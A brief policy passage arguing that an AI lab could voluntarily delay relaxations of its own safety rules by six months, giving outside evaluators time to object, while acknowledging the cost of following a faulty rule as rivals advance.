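Even without a law, a lab could limit how quickly it can change its own rules. If every relaxation took effect six months after its announcement, the model that prompted it would usually fall under the old rule, and outside evaluators would have time to publish their objections. But the lab would sometimes have to follow a faulty rule for those six months while a less careful rival moved ahead.
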